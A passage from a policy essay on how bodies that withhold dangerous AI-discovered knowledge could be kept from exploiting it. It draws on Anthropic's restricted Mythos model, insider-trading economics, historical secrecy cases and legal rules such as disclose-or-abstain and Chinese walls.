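This arrangement has most of the features that make withheld knowledge worrying. A few companies and agencies know of a weakness that the public does not, and one of those agencies, the NSA, collects foreign communications. Their warning is also consistent with responsible handling, since it told people to change their encryption without telling attackers how to break it. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) notes that nobody yet appears to have broken the encryption that protects bank accounts and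 private messages. If the weakness is real but hard to exploit, the NSA may have gained little from knowing about it first.

### The case for giving defenders a head start

Anthropic's argument for restricting Mythos begins with the premise that attackers can exploit a software flaw faster than defenders can repair it. An attacker has to find one flaw and write a program that exploits it. Paganini reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos could do both against a complex Linux target in less than a day for under $2,000. A defender has to find the flaw, confirm it, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. Writing the repair alone took two weeks on average. If everyone had received the model on 7 April, attackers would have had working exploits well before most defenders had repairs.

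Withholding the model from everyone would not have helped for long either. Anthropic expected competitors to catch up within months, and some of them might have released their models without safeguards. Defenders would then have faced the same flood of attacks without having fixed any of the flaws.

The choice of partners also benefits the public. When Apple fixes a flaw in the iPhone, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people without access to Mythos. By contrast, advance knowledge of a market-moving discovery is valuable to a trader because other people don't have it.

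How much a head start achieves depends on how fast people can make repairs. If there are $N$ serious flaws and maintainers repair $k$ of them a week, the share they have repaired after $h$ weeks is

$$\frac{kh}{N}.$$

Maintainers repaired 75 of the open-source flaws in the roughly six weeks between the launch and 22 May, or about 12 a week. At that pace they would repair about 300 in six months, or about 8% of the projected 3,900.

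This estimate is probably too pessimistic. Many maintainers had only just received their reports, and Anthropic thinks it missed some repairs. Companies that own their code also make repairs much faster than volunteers. Mozilla had released all 271 of its repairs by 21 April, and customers of an Anthropic code-scanning product used a publicly available Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The head start helped large software makers most and volunteers who maintain widely used code least.

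The advantage also ended sooner than Anthropic had predicted. Anthropic had forecast that competitors would need 6 to 12 months to catch up. Less than three months later, by August, OpenAI and other developers had introduced models with similar capabilities, according to Defense One. This was about four months after Glasswing launched. The developers restricted some of these models too, so criminals did not get access to all of them at once, but Anthropic no longer decided alone who could have this ability.

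Critics have a better case about who makes the choice than about the choice itself. Anthropic picked the first 50 or so organisations privately and named only eleven of them. No public body reviewed its reasons, and companies it left out had nowhere to appeal. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work, but setting one up in April would have taken time, and every week of delay would have shortened the head start.

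### Who gained from access

The evidence is better for some advantages than for others.

| Who had access | Possible advantage | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Large software makers | Safer products before similar models spread | Well documented, though the makers counted most of the flaws themselves |
| JPMorganChase | Earlier knowledge of flaws in software that other banks also use | Its access is documented; any lead over other banks is an inference |
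| Security companies such as CrowdStrike | Better products, and a selling point that excluded rivals lacked | Their access is documented; any extra sales are an inference |
| Anthropic | Paying customers, and a stronger position in its dispute with the Defense Department | Officials' interest in Mythos is well reported; the effect on sales is an inference |
| NSA | Safer government systems and new ways into foreign networks | Unnamed sources report both uses; nobody has shown a successful attack |

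Anthropic's political gain is the clearest benefit unrelated to repairing software. The Defense Department had tried to cut the company off in February, but by April other departments wanted Mythos and the White House was negotiating for it. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, an administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and said it was using Mythos to find "friendly ears in the government", and was succeeding. Anthropic may have been sincere about the danger and still have benefited from being the only company that could offer the model.

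### How a restricted model differs from an archive

Each Glasswing partner could ask Mythos new questions but had no automatic right to see what the others had found. No partner held the whole collection of flaws. Anthropic may have been able to see much more, depending on what records it kept of its customers' work, and it did hold the results of its own open-source scan.

Software flaws are also unusually easy to make harmless. When a software maker fixes a flaw, the flaw loses most of its value to attackers, so an archive of flaws becomes less dangerous as defenders work through it. Nobody can protect people against a pathogen recipe that quickly. Glasswing is therefore a favourable case for withholding, and its success with software would not show that the same arrangement is safe for other dangerous answers.

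Mythos can act as well as answer questions. It can write and run an exploit without human help, so a partner that misuses it needs less skill and fewer staff than someone who has only a written description of a flaw.

A developer can withdraw access to a model, but not the knowledge users have already gained from it. In June, the NSA's red teams, who test the government's own systems by attacking them, lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it had come through Glasswing, according to an official cited by Defense One (2026). They could no longer use Mythos to search for new flaws, but they still knew about the ones they had already found. That same month, the US government ordered a suspension of access to two newer Anthropic models.

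## Economic advantage from withheld knowledge

Someone who knows a withheld answer may be able to make money from it, either by using it to produce something, as a manufacturer does with a secret process, or by trading on what it implies for prices.

### Making and trading

Making something is usually slower and more expensive. Suppose that a component sells for $10 and costs every factory $8 to make, and that the cheap manufacturing process from the four sample answers cuts that cost to $5. A sponsor that sells a million components a year would earn an extra $3 million a year for as long as nobody else had the process. But if rivals rediscover it four months later and can refit their factories as quickly as the sponsor did, the sponsor's lead is worth only about $1 million, which may not cover the cost of refitting.

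A trader could profit without a factory by borrowing shares in the sponsor's competitors, selling them, and buying them back at a lower price once the cheap components have hurt those companies. A few days' warning might be enough. If AI models keep catching up with one another within months, periods of exclusivity will be short, which will favour trading over manufacturing.

The sponsor's use of the process can also benefit others, because the same components take less labour and material to make and customers may eventually pay less. The trader produces nothing, and her profit comes from the people on the other side of her trades.

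### Hirshleifer on early knowledge

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, showed that early knowledge can be worth a great deal to one person and nothing to society. His example has two possible futures, such as good and bad weather. Everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the weather is good or 80 if it is bad. They all think good weather has a 60% chance. They can trade promises of next year's corn. A promise of one unit costs 0.3 units of today's corn if it pays out only in good weather, and 0.5 if it pays out only in bad weather. At these prices, each person's wealth is worth 200 units of today's corn.

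Suppose one person learns that the weather will be good. He puts all his wealth, 200 units, into promises of corn to be delivered if the weather is good, at a price of 0.3 each. When the news comes out, the price rises to 0.5 and his wealth grows to 333 units. There is no more corn than before, so his gain of 133 comes from his neighbours. If everyone had learned the news at the same time, prices would have changed, but each person would have had the same amount of corn as before.

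The result changes when people can also decide what to plant. In Hirshleifer's version, giving up one unit of corn today yields 2.5 extra units next year, but each person must choose between a crop that grows only in good weather and one that grows only in bad. The bad-weather crop is worth more at the original prices, so everyone chooses it. Public news of coming good weather would have a real benefit, because everyone would switch crops. But if only one person has the news, he still plants the bad-weather crop, because he can sell the promise of it to people who don't know it will fail, so his knowledge makes him richer without improving what he plants.

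A new alloy or a cipher attack stays unknown until someone discovers it, unlike the weather, which everyone eventually sees. Hirshleifer thought much the same reasoning applied to discoveries. His best-known example is Eli Whitney, who in 1794 patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds. Whitney and his partners planned to do all the ginning themselves, buying raw cotton and selling it clean. Others copied the machine, and he spent years trying to enforce the patent, largely without success.

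Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney had overlooked another way to profit. The cotton gin was bound to affect the price of cotton, the value of land that could grow it, the prices that slaveholders paid for enslaved people, and the prospects of companies that stored and shipped cotton. Whitney knew about the machine before anyone else and could have bought land or shares in these companies, but apparently he did not.

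The profit from such trades need not be proportional to the invention's usefulness. Hirshleifer noted that a small improvement in locomotives might lead planners to choose a different railway route, making some landowners rich and ruining others. By the same reasoning, a withheld answer of little scientific interest could be extremely valuable to a trader.

Hirshleifer also saw limits on this kind of profit. An inventor may have little money to bet. She could sell the information to someone richer, but it is hard to prove that a secret is genuine without giving it away. Prices also depend on many things besides the invention, so Whitney could not be sure that cotton would get cheaper. A war or a bad harvest might have pushed its price up. These limits constrain a reviewer with modest savings more than a sponsor with a large investment fund.

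Someone who has already placed a bet has a strong reason to publicise the news, since the price will not move until others learn it. Hirshleifer regarded this as socially useful, because public news improves people's decisions about what to produce. Such financial interests are a problem when the knowledge is dangerous, because the decision whether to release it is supposed to depend on public safety. A holder who has bet against a bank's shares would profit from leaking a way to break the bank's cipher, while a sponsor that owns the threatened mine would profit from withholding the battery discovery.

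Economists still disagree about how much society gains when traders acquire private information. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that proposals range from subsidising the search for information to taxing transactions to discourage speculation, and they describe the welfare effects of such policies as largely unexplored. Hirshleifer's corn example is an extreme case, since prices in real markets can help people decide what to build, but only if those prices reflect what informed traders know.

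### How much one trader can make

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) calculates how much a trader can gain from a secret and how much of the secret the price comes to reflect. Its simplest model has a single round of trading in one share. The share's true value, $v$, will become public after trading, but only the insider knows it beforehand. Everyone else expects a value of $p_0$, with standard deviation $\sigma_v$, so a large $\sigma_v$ means an important secret.

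The insider buys $x$ shares, or sells if $x$ is negative. Other people trade for reasons unrelated to the secret, such as needing cash for a house. Their combined order is $u$, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sigma_u$. Dealers see only the total, $x+u$, and set the price at their best estimate of the share's value given that total. A large total makes them suspect the insider is buying, so they raise the price.

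The insider therefore faces a trade-off, because each extra share she buys pushes up the price of all the shares she is buying. If $v$ and $u$ follow normal distributions, her best order is

$$x=\frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_v}(v-p_0),$$

and the dealers set the price at

$$p=p_0+\frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}(x+u).$$

Her expected profit, before she learns the particular secret, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_v\sigma_u.$$

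Suppose that $\sigma_v$ is $10 a share and $\sigma_u$ is 100,000 shares. The insider's expected profit is then $500,000. For example, suppose people expect the share to be worth $50 and the insider learns that it is worth $60. She buys 100,000 shares. If the other orders cancel out, the dealers set the price at $55, and she makes $5 on each share. The dealers break even on average, so her profit comes from people trading for other reasons.

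Trading reduces the variance of what the public does not know from $\sigma_v^2$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_v^2$, so the price reflects only half of the private information. In the example, the standard deviation falls from $10 to about $7. A holder can therefore profit from an answer without publishing it, but her trading reveals to others part of what it implies.

If uninformed trading doubles, the insider doubles her order and her expected profit, and the price reveals no more than before. So the same secret is worth more in a busy market, because a large trade is easier to hide there. Kyle also found that if the insider can trade continuously over a period, she spreads out her purchases and expects to make twice as much, or $1 million in the example. By the end of trading, the price reflects everything she knows about the share's value.

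If ten holders of the same answer trade on it in a single round without coordinating, the model gives a combined expected profit of about $290,000, less than one would make alone, because they compete with one another. Only about a tenth of the original variance is still hidden afterwards. A large withholding body whose members all trade would therefore reveal more and earn less in total than a single dishonest member.

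Real traders worry about losses and prosecution, which the model leaves out. It also assumes that the true value becomes public after trading. This assumption fits the battery discovery, which the withholding body plans to publish in a week, but not a pathogen recipe that it intends to keep secret forever. A trader who knows an answer that stays secret can profit only if something else moves the price, such as a leak, an attack or the sponsor's own use of the answer.

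### Secret coup plans and share prices

Some of the best evidence that official secrets reach markets comes from the Cold War. *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) examined share prices around secret decisions by the United States and its allies to overthrow foreign governments. Several of these governments had seized property from foreign companies. The companies could expect to get it back after a successful coup, so their shares should have risen when investors learned that one was planned. If the plans had stayed secret, the shares should not have reacted before the coup began.

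"Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information" examines CIA attempts to change a government where the planning documents are now public and the targeted government had seized property from a publicly traded company. Five countries met these conditions: Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. The researchers identified 22 secret events in the documents, such as a president approving a coup or an official committee granting at least $1 million to bring a government down. The events included decisions to cancel an operation, which the researchers expected to lower share prices.

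They then calculated abnormal returns, the part of a share's rise or fall that general market movements do not explain. They scaled the results to a company that had lost all its property, because the companies had lost different amounts. Such a company's shares gained an average of 9.4% over the four days beginning with an authorisation, and 13.4% over 16 days. Kyle's model predicts this slow rise if informed people spread out their purchases.

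No company in the sample had lost everything. The average loss was 17.9% of a company's value, so someone who invested in an average company on the day of a secret decision would actually have gained about 1.6% by the fourth day, before costs. United Fruit, which had lost land in Guatemala, gained 2.4%, and the mining company Union Minière gained 7.6% in the Congo case.

The results differ greatly from country to country.

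| Country | Companies | Secret events | Four-day gain for a company that had lost everything | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 6 | 4 | 1.7% | None |
| Congo | 1 | 5 | 22.7% | Weak |
| Cuba | 11 | 6 | −1.4% | None |
| Guatemala | 1 | 4 | 16.5% | Strong |
| Iran | 1 | 3 | 7.4% | Strong |

The headline figure of 9.4% is the average of these five numbers. Most of it comes from three countries with one company each, and 12 events is a small sample.

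Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. In 18 of the 22 cases the return was better than the median from a period before any of the seizures, which would happen by luck less than once in 200 tries. Dube and colleagues also moved the event dates by 5 to 40 days in either direction and found no significant effect on any of the false dates. Similar companies that had lost no property did not gain. Dropping every day on which the *New York Times* had mentioned both the country and its leader raised the estimated gain to 12.5%, although it also removed Congo and more than two-thirds of the data. When officials secretly called off a coup, shares in a company that had lost everything fell by 11.7% over four days.

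Share prices rose less after the coups than after the secret decisions to authorise them. In the four successful cases, a company that had lost all its assets gained about 12% on average on the first day of the new government. Dube and colleagues estimate that the earlier authorisations had together added roughly three times as much. This assumes that nothing else connected with the coups moved the shares in between, so the ratio is only approximate. But it suggests that most of the gain came before the public knew about the coups.

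Cuba is the exception, because shares in companies with property there did not respond to secret decisions about the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 or the operation that followed it. Dube and colleagues suggest that American hostility to Cuba was so open that investors already expected an attack. President Kennedy reportedly complained that Castro did not need spies because he could read the newspapers. They also suggest that investors may have doubted the invasion would work. The first explanation fits Kyle's model well, because a secret that everyone has guessed has a $\sigma_v$ close to zero.

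The study cannot identify the traders. Officials may have bought shares, told friends at the companies, or talked carelessly to someone who told a banker, and the price data are consistent with all of these routes. There were plenty of opportunities, since Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA during the Guatemalan coup, had sat on United Fruit's board, and the agency had recruited many of its early leaders from Wall Street. The data also don't show whether the prospect of profit influenced any government's decision to support a coup.

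The secrets were political and highly classified, yet they affected prices within days. Anyone designing a body that withholds knowledge should therefore expect some of it to reach investors, even if no document leaks.

### When secrecy destroys value

Withholding an answer can also greatly reduce its value, including to the people who found it. The best evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office ordered the owners of more than 11,000 patent applications to keep their inventions secret. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used the archives to identify 8,475 of these applications and tracked what happened to them and the firms that filed them.

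The orders covered about one in every 25 applications filed during the war, on subjects that included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. An inventor who received one could not tell others about the invention or obtain a patent on it. Breaking the order could mean losing the patent rights, a fine of $10,000 and up to two years in prison. The inventor could offer the invention to the government, and could seek payment for its use if a patent eventually came through, but had no right of appeal.

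Four government bodies advised on the secrecy orders. Any one of them could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office would lift an order early. Reaching agreement took two to six months, and an official at the time admitted that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave the order in place. Most orders lasted until November 1945, when the Patent Office cancelled nearly all of them. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

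For many firms, the effects lasted much longer than the orders. Firms that had received many secrecy orders in a field became less likely to patent in that field after the war, and remained so until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time. The decline was mainly among firms that had not worked on the government's wartime research, and so had no obvious customer for an invention they could not sell to the public.

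Gross also examined Du Pont's catalogues of specialty chemicals. Until the late 1940s, chemicals that had first appeared in a secret patent application were less likely to be on sale. The evidence covers only one company, but it shows that secrecy kept products off the market.

Secrecy also hurt other inventors. Later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had stayed secret for a long time, which suggests that fewer people built on them. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from ITIF, a think tank that studies innovation policy, cites an earlier version of the research, which found that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, which had usually been secret for longer.

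Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, which complicates these results. A firm that had suffered under secrecy orders might have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, so some of the lost patents may represent hidden inventions. The officials who ran the programme worried about this in 1945, when they discussed continuing it in peacetime. But Gross also looked at about 20,000 other applications that officials had considered for secrecy and decided against, and found no similar drop in citations for those.

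The secrecy orders also seem to have kept information from the public. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents, such as "radar" and "penicillin", became much more common in books and other patents after 1945. Other wartime censorship probably helped to keep these subjects out of print, so the orders may explain only part of this pattern.

If a withholding body treated the cheap manufacturing process the same way, the public would lose the cheap goods and other engineers would lose the chance to improve on the process. The developer might lose its reason to look for such processes. A state sponsor could still use the process in its own arms factories, so secrecy would both reduce the benefit and shift it from the developer and the public to the state.

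Some companies might even prefer secrecy. Gross found that the orders affected large firms less, and he suggests that established companies can benefit when nobody can build on recent inventions and compete with them. A large company that sponsored a withholding body could gain in the same way.

### Trading on unreleased AI

There is already some evidence of people betting on what AI companies have not yet announced. *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (Tech Times, February 2026), citing WIRED, reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the bets.

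Bets on Polymarket, one of the largest of these sites, are public, although the bettors use pseudonyms. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, found 77 suspicious bets connected with events at OpenAI, placed from 60 accounts. In one case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before the company announced its web browser. The timing suggests inside knowledge but does not show who had it. Someone outside the company may have heard about the launch from a supplier or a journalist.

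Banyan Hill's *The Future Is an Asset*, an investment newsletter, reports that federal prosecutors have also charged a Google employee with using confidential company information to bet on Polymarket. It does not say whether the information concerned AI.

These cases involve product launches and other company news, so they are weak evidence about dangerous answers. But they show that people close to AI companies can find somewhere to bet on a secret even when it has no obvious effect on a share price. Hirshleifer thought the most important limit on speculation was the lack of markets for betting on one event without also betting on everything else. Prediction markets partly remove that limit. Whitney could have bet on whether cotton would fall below a certain price, and an AI company's employee can bet on whether a model will come out by the end of the month.

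Members of a withholding body would be in an even better position than that employee, because they help decide the outcome. A member who expects to vote against releasing an answer could first bet that it will stay secret. She would not need to understand the answer or wait for anyone to publish it.

The amounts could also grow. Banyan Hill cites Pew Research figures showing that monthly trading on Polymarket and its main competitor, Kalshi, rose from less than $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. In Kyle's model, a fivefold increase in uninformed trading makes the same secret worth five times as much. But bets about AI companies may have grown more slowly than the total, and a large bet is hard to hide when few people are betting on the same question.

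There is little evidence that unreleased AI capabilities move share prices. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their most advanced internal models were too powerful to release safely. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) pointed out that a model nobody can buy earns no revenue, and that the share prices of chip suppliers and data-centre builders depend on new models coming out on schedule. But it said investors had so far treated safety concerns as background noise, which is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement of prices.

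If the commentator is right about what those share prices depend on, knowing early that a model will be withheld is valuable in itself. An employee who learned of a long delay before investors did could sell shares in a chip supplier without knowing anything about what the model can do.

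## Rules that forbid holders to use what they withhold

An employee who sells shares on early news of a delayed model may or may not break the law, depending on whom she owes a duty to. Trading law also covers only one way of using a secret. A withholding body that wanted to stop its members and sponsor from exploiting what they know could choose among five kinds of rule:

- A non-use rule forbids holders to act on withheld knowledge for their own or their sponsor's benefit. The strictest version, a total ban, forbids them to act on it for anyone's benefit.
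- A defence-only rule lets them use the knowledge to protect against the danger and for nothing else.
- A disclose-or-abstain rule lets them act only after everyone else has the knowledge too.
- A surrender rule lets them act but takes away the profit.
- A separation rule forbids the people who judge an answer to belong to, or advise, any organisation that could use it.

Courts and legislatures have tried versions of all five, mostly on ordinary business secrets.

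### The ban on patent office staff

Patent examiners read about inventions before the public does, so American law restricts their own dealings in patents. The statute, 35 U.S.C. § 4, which appears in the USPTO's *309 Restrictions Upon Employees of U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, forbids the office's staff to apply for a patent, or to acquire any interest in one, while they work there and for a year afterwards. The only exception is for patents they inherit. If they apply later, they cannot claim a priority date earlier than one year after they left.

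The ban covers every patent, including those in fields the employee has never examined. Nobody has to prove that an examiner used a secret application, because owning the patent is enough to break the rule. A withholding body could copy this by forbidding members to own shares in any company, whatever they have read. Such a simple rule also stops harmless acts. For example, an examiner of medical patents who thinks of a better bicycle brake has to wait to patent it.

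The one-year limit would be long enough for the battery discovery and for anything a rival's model will find within four months. But a typical zero-day stays secret for about five years, and a pathogen recipe should stay secret for much longer.

### Use for defence only

Lawyers who read an opponent's confidential documents work under a similar rule. Court orders typically let them use the documents only for the current lawsuit, as the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patent cases, explains in *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010). Project Glasswing applied the same idea to an AI model when it gave its partners Mythos for defensive work.

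Defence isn't limited to known parties or a fixed period, as a lawsuit is. A holder who knows how to break a cipher can defend people by replacing it and urging others to do the same. An intelligence agency will argue that reading a hostile state's messages also protects people, and it will sometimes be right. If defence includes spying, the rule forbids very little that a state would want to do with a broken cipher.

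With the pathogen recipe, defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, so outsiders find it hard to tell biodefence from preparation for war. Even the battery discovery raises the problem, because a pension manager who sells her shares in the doomed mine protects her pensioners but passes the loss to whoever buys the shares.

A body could make the rule easier to apply by listing permitted acts, such as writing a software patch or making a vaccine, and by requiring holders to share the result. Giving everyone the patch removes the holder's advantage. Without the sharing requirement, a holder could gain an advantage by reserving a vaccine for one army. States would probably resist such a list because it would exclude some real protection, including most intelligence work.

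### Disclose or abstain

In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a hole near Timmins, Ontario, and found copper and zinc along about 600 feet of it. The company wanted to buy the surrounding land before anyone else knew, so its president told the exploration team to keep the result secret even from other directors. The team hid the hole and deliberately drilled a worthless core elsewhere.

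According to *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* (1968), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, some of those who knew of the discovery began buying. Before the discovery, they and the people they were said to have tipped off owned 1,135 of the company's shares. By the end of March they owned 8,235 shares and 12,300 calls (options to buy shares at a fixed price). The share price rose from about $17 when drilling began to about $58 in May, a month after the company announced the find.

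The court held that anyone with important inside information must either disclose it to the investing public or abstain from trading. The employees could not disclose the find because the company had a legitimate reason for secrecy, so the court ruled that they should not have traded.

The court decided whether information was important by considering both how likely an event was and how large its effect would be. A reviewer who traded on an AI's answer therefore could not excuse the trade by pointing out that the answer was unconfirmed. If a battery discovery has a 10% chance of being real and would wipe out a mine worth $2 billion, the expected loss is $200 million, which investors would want to know about. Insiders must also wait to trade until the news has reached the public. One director telephoned his broker minutes after the company had read its announcement to journalists, and the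 court found that he had traded too early.

Knowing a secret doesn't always create this duty. Vincent Chiarella worked for a printer that prepared documents for takeover bids. The documents used false names for the companies, but he worked out the real ones, according to LexPlug's case summary, *Chiarella v. United States*. He bought shares in the target companies and made about $30,000. The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1980 because he had no relationship of trust with the people who sold him the shares.

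The court later accepted another basis for prosecuting such traders in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm advising a company on a bid for Pillsbury, a food producer. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4 million. He had no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but the court held that he could still be guilty of fraud because he had secretly misused information that his firm and its client had trusted him with.

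Because this theory rests on a duty to the source of the information, it appears to let defendants escape liability by disclosing their plans, as Freeman (2007) notes in *Can Disclosure Set You Free?*. A trader who tells the source about her planned trade is no longer deceiving it. A reviewer might therefore tell her sponsor that she plans to bet against the mine, and if the sponsor did not object, the other investors would have little protection. American regulators avoided this problem for takeover bids by banning trades on secret news of a bid, whether or not the trader breaches a duty. The Supreme Court upheld that ban in the same case, according to LexPlug's *United States v. O'Hagan*. A body that withholds knowledge would need a ban of this type.

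The disclose-or-abstain rule lets people choose between disclosing what they know and not trading on it. Someone who holds a pathogen recipe does not have that choice, because publishing the recipe would cause the harm that the body exists to prevent. For her, the rule is a ban on trading that lasts as long as the secret does. The ban would last a week for the battery discovery, but for the recipe it could mean that she may never again buy shares in a vaccine maker. The rule does not cover uses other than trading, such as reading an enemy's messages or opening a factory.

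### Handing over the profit

English trust law shows how strict a surrender rule can be. Thomas Boardman was solicitor to a family trust that owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. He and Tom Phipps, a member of the family, attended its annual meeting on the trust's behalf and left convinced that somebody had to take control of the company. *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), a House of Lords decision usually known as *Boardman v Phipps*, records that one of the trustees refused to consider having the trust buy the remaining shares "under any circumstances", but was "only too glad" when the two men offered to buy them with their own money. They bought control, reorganised the company and made a large profit, and the trust's shares also gained value.

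Tom's brother John sued for his five-eighteenths share of the profit and won. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by three votes to two that the men had used information and an opportunity that came to them while they acted for the trust. It held them liable even though they had been honest and the trust was better off.

The UK Supreme Court, in *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), refused to soften the rule. Three men had left two firms and taken with them the business opportunity of recovering a dead Georgian businessman's scattered fortune for his family. They made $179 million from it. They argued that the court should consider whether they would have made the same money without doing anything wrong. The court declined to speculate about that and asked whether the profit owed its existence, to a significant extent, to information or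 some other advantage that came with their position. The men kept 25% as payment for their work and skill and had to hand over the other $134 million.

This matters for withheld knowledge because "I would have made the profit anyway" is a natural excuse wherever rediscovery is likely. Under the English rule, a reviewer would lose her profit even if her own laboratory had truly been four months from finding the battery material.

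But the rule takes away only profit. A state that reads foreign messages, or extracts a concession by threatening to release a disease, earns no money to surrender. Where there is a profit, it goes to the person or company to whom the holder owes loyalty, who can also give informed consent to her keeping it. If reviewers owe their loyalty to the sponsor, a surrender rule just moves the profit from the reviewer to the sponsor. It protects outsiders only if the holders owe their loyalty to the public.

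### Keeping reviewers away from users

*In re Deutsche Bank* concerned Charles Macedo, a lawyer whose client was suing the bank over patents on a financial service. The case would let him see the bank's confidential documents, but his client also had nineteen related patent applications pending. If Macedo worked on those, he might shape them to cover something he had read about in the bank's files, perhaps without meaning to. An interim order required him either to leave the documents unread or to stay out of patent work in that field until a year after the case ended.

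The Federal Circuit told judges to assess each patent lawyer individually because the risk varies with the lawyer's work. A lawyer who only files paperwork has little chance to use what she reads, while one who decides what a patent should claim has plenty. Judges must also weigh the risk against the harm to a client who loses its chosen lawyer. The court required the length and scope of any bar to match the risk. Ordinary financial data, for instance, would not normally justify a bar.

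The court noticed that the qualities that make a lawyer valuable to a client's patent work often also create the risk. A body that withholds knowledge would have the same problem. Cryptographers are best able to judge an attack on a cipher, but many of them advise companies or governments. If the body excluded all of them, it might misjudge the attack.

Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, published in 1989, turned separation into a rule that a computer can apply. They had in mind a financial firm whose analysts advise many companies. The computer sorts its files by company and groups competing companies into classes, such as banks or oil companies. Write $c(f)$ for the company that a file $f$ concerns and $k(f)$ for its class. An analyst may open $f$ only if, for every file $r$ that she has already read,

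$$c(f)=c(r)\quad\text{or}\quad k(f)\neq k(r).$$

A new analyst can open any company's files. Once she reads a file on one oil company, she can no longer open the files on any other oil company, though she can still choose a bank and open its files. A further rule stops her from copying the oil company's secrets into the bank's files, where a colleague who advises a rival oil company might read them.

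A withholding body could put the withheld battery answer in the same class as its sponsor's files on batteries and mining investments. A reviewer who opened the answer would then lose access to those files, and an engineer who had already read the files could not open the answer.

Brewer and Nash proved that a firm using such a system must employ at least as many analysts as there are companies in the largest class, so a class of five car makers requires at least five analysts. Even five may not be enough, because if all of them read the same oil company's files, none of them can open its competitor's. A body that reviewed answers in a small field could likewise run out of eligible reviewers if they had all read something that disqualified them.

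The model lets everyone read data disguised to hide which company it concerns. Brewer and Nash assumed that this disguise can work if there is enough data to keep readers from guessing the company. Chiarella identified companies despite their false names, which shows how the disguise can fail. The computer also records only what people read on it, not what they hear elsewhere.

### What holders cannot unlearn

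Of the five rules, only separation does not depend on people ignoring what they know. The Federal Circuit quoted an earlier court's remark that it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information once learned". A reviewer may keep a promise not to copy an answer, but she can't choose her next research project as though she had never read it.

The hardest thing to set aside is knowledge of which lines of research will fail. Suppose that there are $n$ candidate battery materials, that exactly one of them works, and that each takes a year to test. A researcher who tests them in random order needs on average

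$$\frac{n+1}{2}$$

years to find it. If she already knows that $k$ of them fail, she needs $(n-k+1)/2$ years, which saves $k/2$. With ten candidates, a reviewer who has read about five failures can expect to finish in 3 years, while her competitors need 5.5.

She has copied nothing. Her notebooks would show some good early choices, and a competitor who suspected her would have to prove why she left five experiments undone. To obey a total ban strictly, she would have to spend years testing materials she knew would fail, which no sensible employer would pay for. A sponsor's research director who decides which projects to fund could benefit in the same way from one brief conversation.

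The remaining remedies are to keep reviewers out of the field for as long as the knowledge is useful, or to publish the failures so that everyone saves the time. Publication works well for batteries and usually for ciphers, where Peikert has asked AI companies to do this. But it is a bad remedy for the pathogen, because a list of failed designs would also shorten a terrorist's search.

### The rules applied to the four answers

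| Rule | Cipher break | Pathogen recipe | Cheap process that also helps to make weapons | Market-moving discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Stops spying, but also stops holders from replacing the cipher | Stops an attack, but also a vaccine | Stops new weapons, but also cheap goods | Stops trading at little cost to the public |
| Defence only | Allows a replacement, but spying can pass as defence | Allows a vaccine, but much of the work also helps an attacker | Has few clear uses to allow | Has almost nothing to allow |
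| Disclose or abstain | Covers trading only, usually until users have switched | Bans related trades indefinitely | Covers trading but not manufacturing | Works well |
| Surrender of profit | Misses spying, which earns no money | Misses threats made for political ends | Works if accountants can measure the profit | Works well |
| Separation | Keeps reviewers out of intelligence agencies | Keeps reviewers out of weapons laboratories and perhaps vaccine ones | Keeps reviewers out of factories that could use it | Keeps reviewers out of investment funds |

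The most detailed rules that courts have developed are about money, so they fit the battery discovery best. They help much less with the cipher break and the pathogen recipe, whose value to a holder is mainly military or political. For those, a body would have to rely on separation and a non-use or defence-only rule, although holders can easily describe an attack as defence.

### Cures that nobody may use

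A total ban on use could lead to deaths. Suppose that the pathogen recipe also reveals that a cheap existing drug cures a common infection. Holders who obeyed the ban would have to watch patients die of something they knew how to treat. In the cipher case, obeying the ban would be close to absurd, because a holder would have to keep sending her own medical records through a cipher she knew was broken. Nor would the ban prevent an unfair advantage in these cases, since nobody gains an advantage from a cure that everyone receives.

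Supporters of a ban can reply that it only stops holders from deciding for themselves whether to use what they withhold. A separate public authority, with no stake in the result, could still approve specific uses. The body would propose the treatment, the authority would approve it, and any manufacturer could then supply the drug while the recipe stayed secret. The American agencies did something like this in December 2026, when they told operators of sensitive systems to stop using certain encryption methods but did not describe any weakness.

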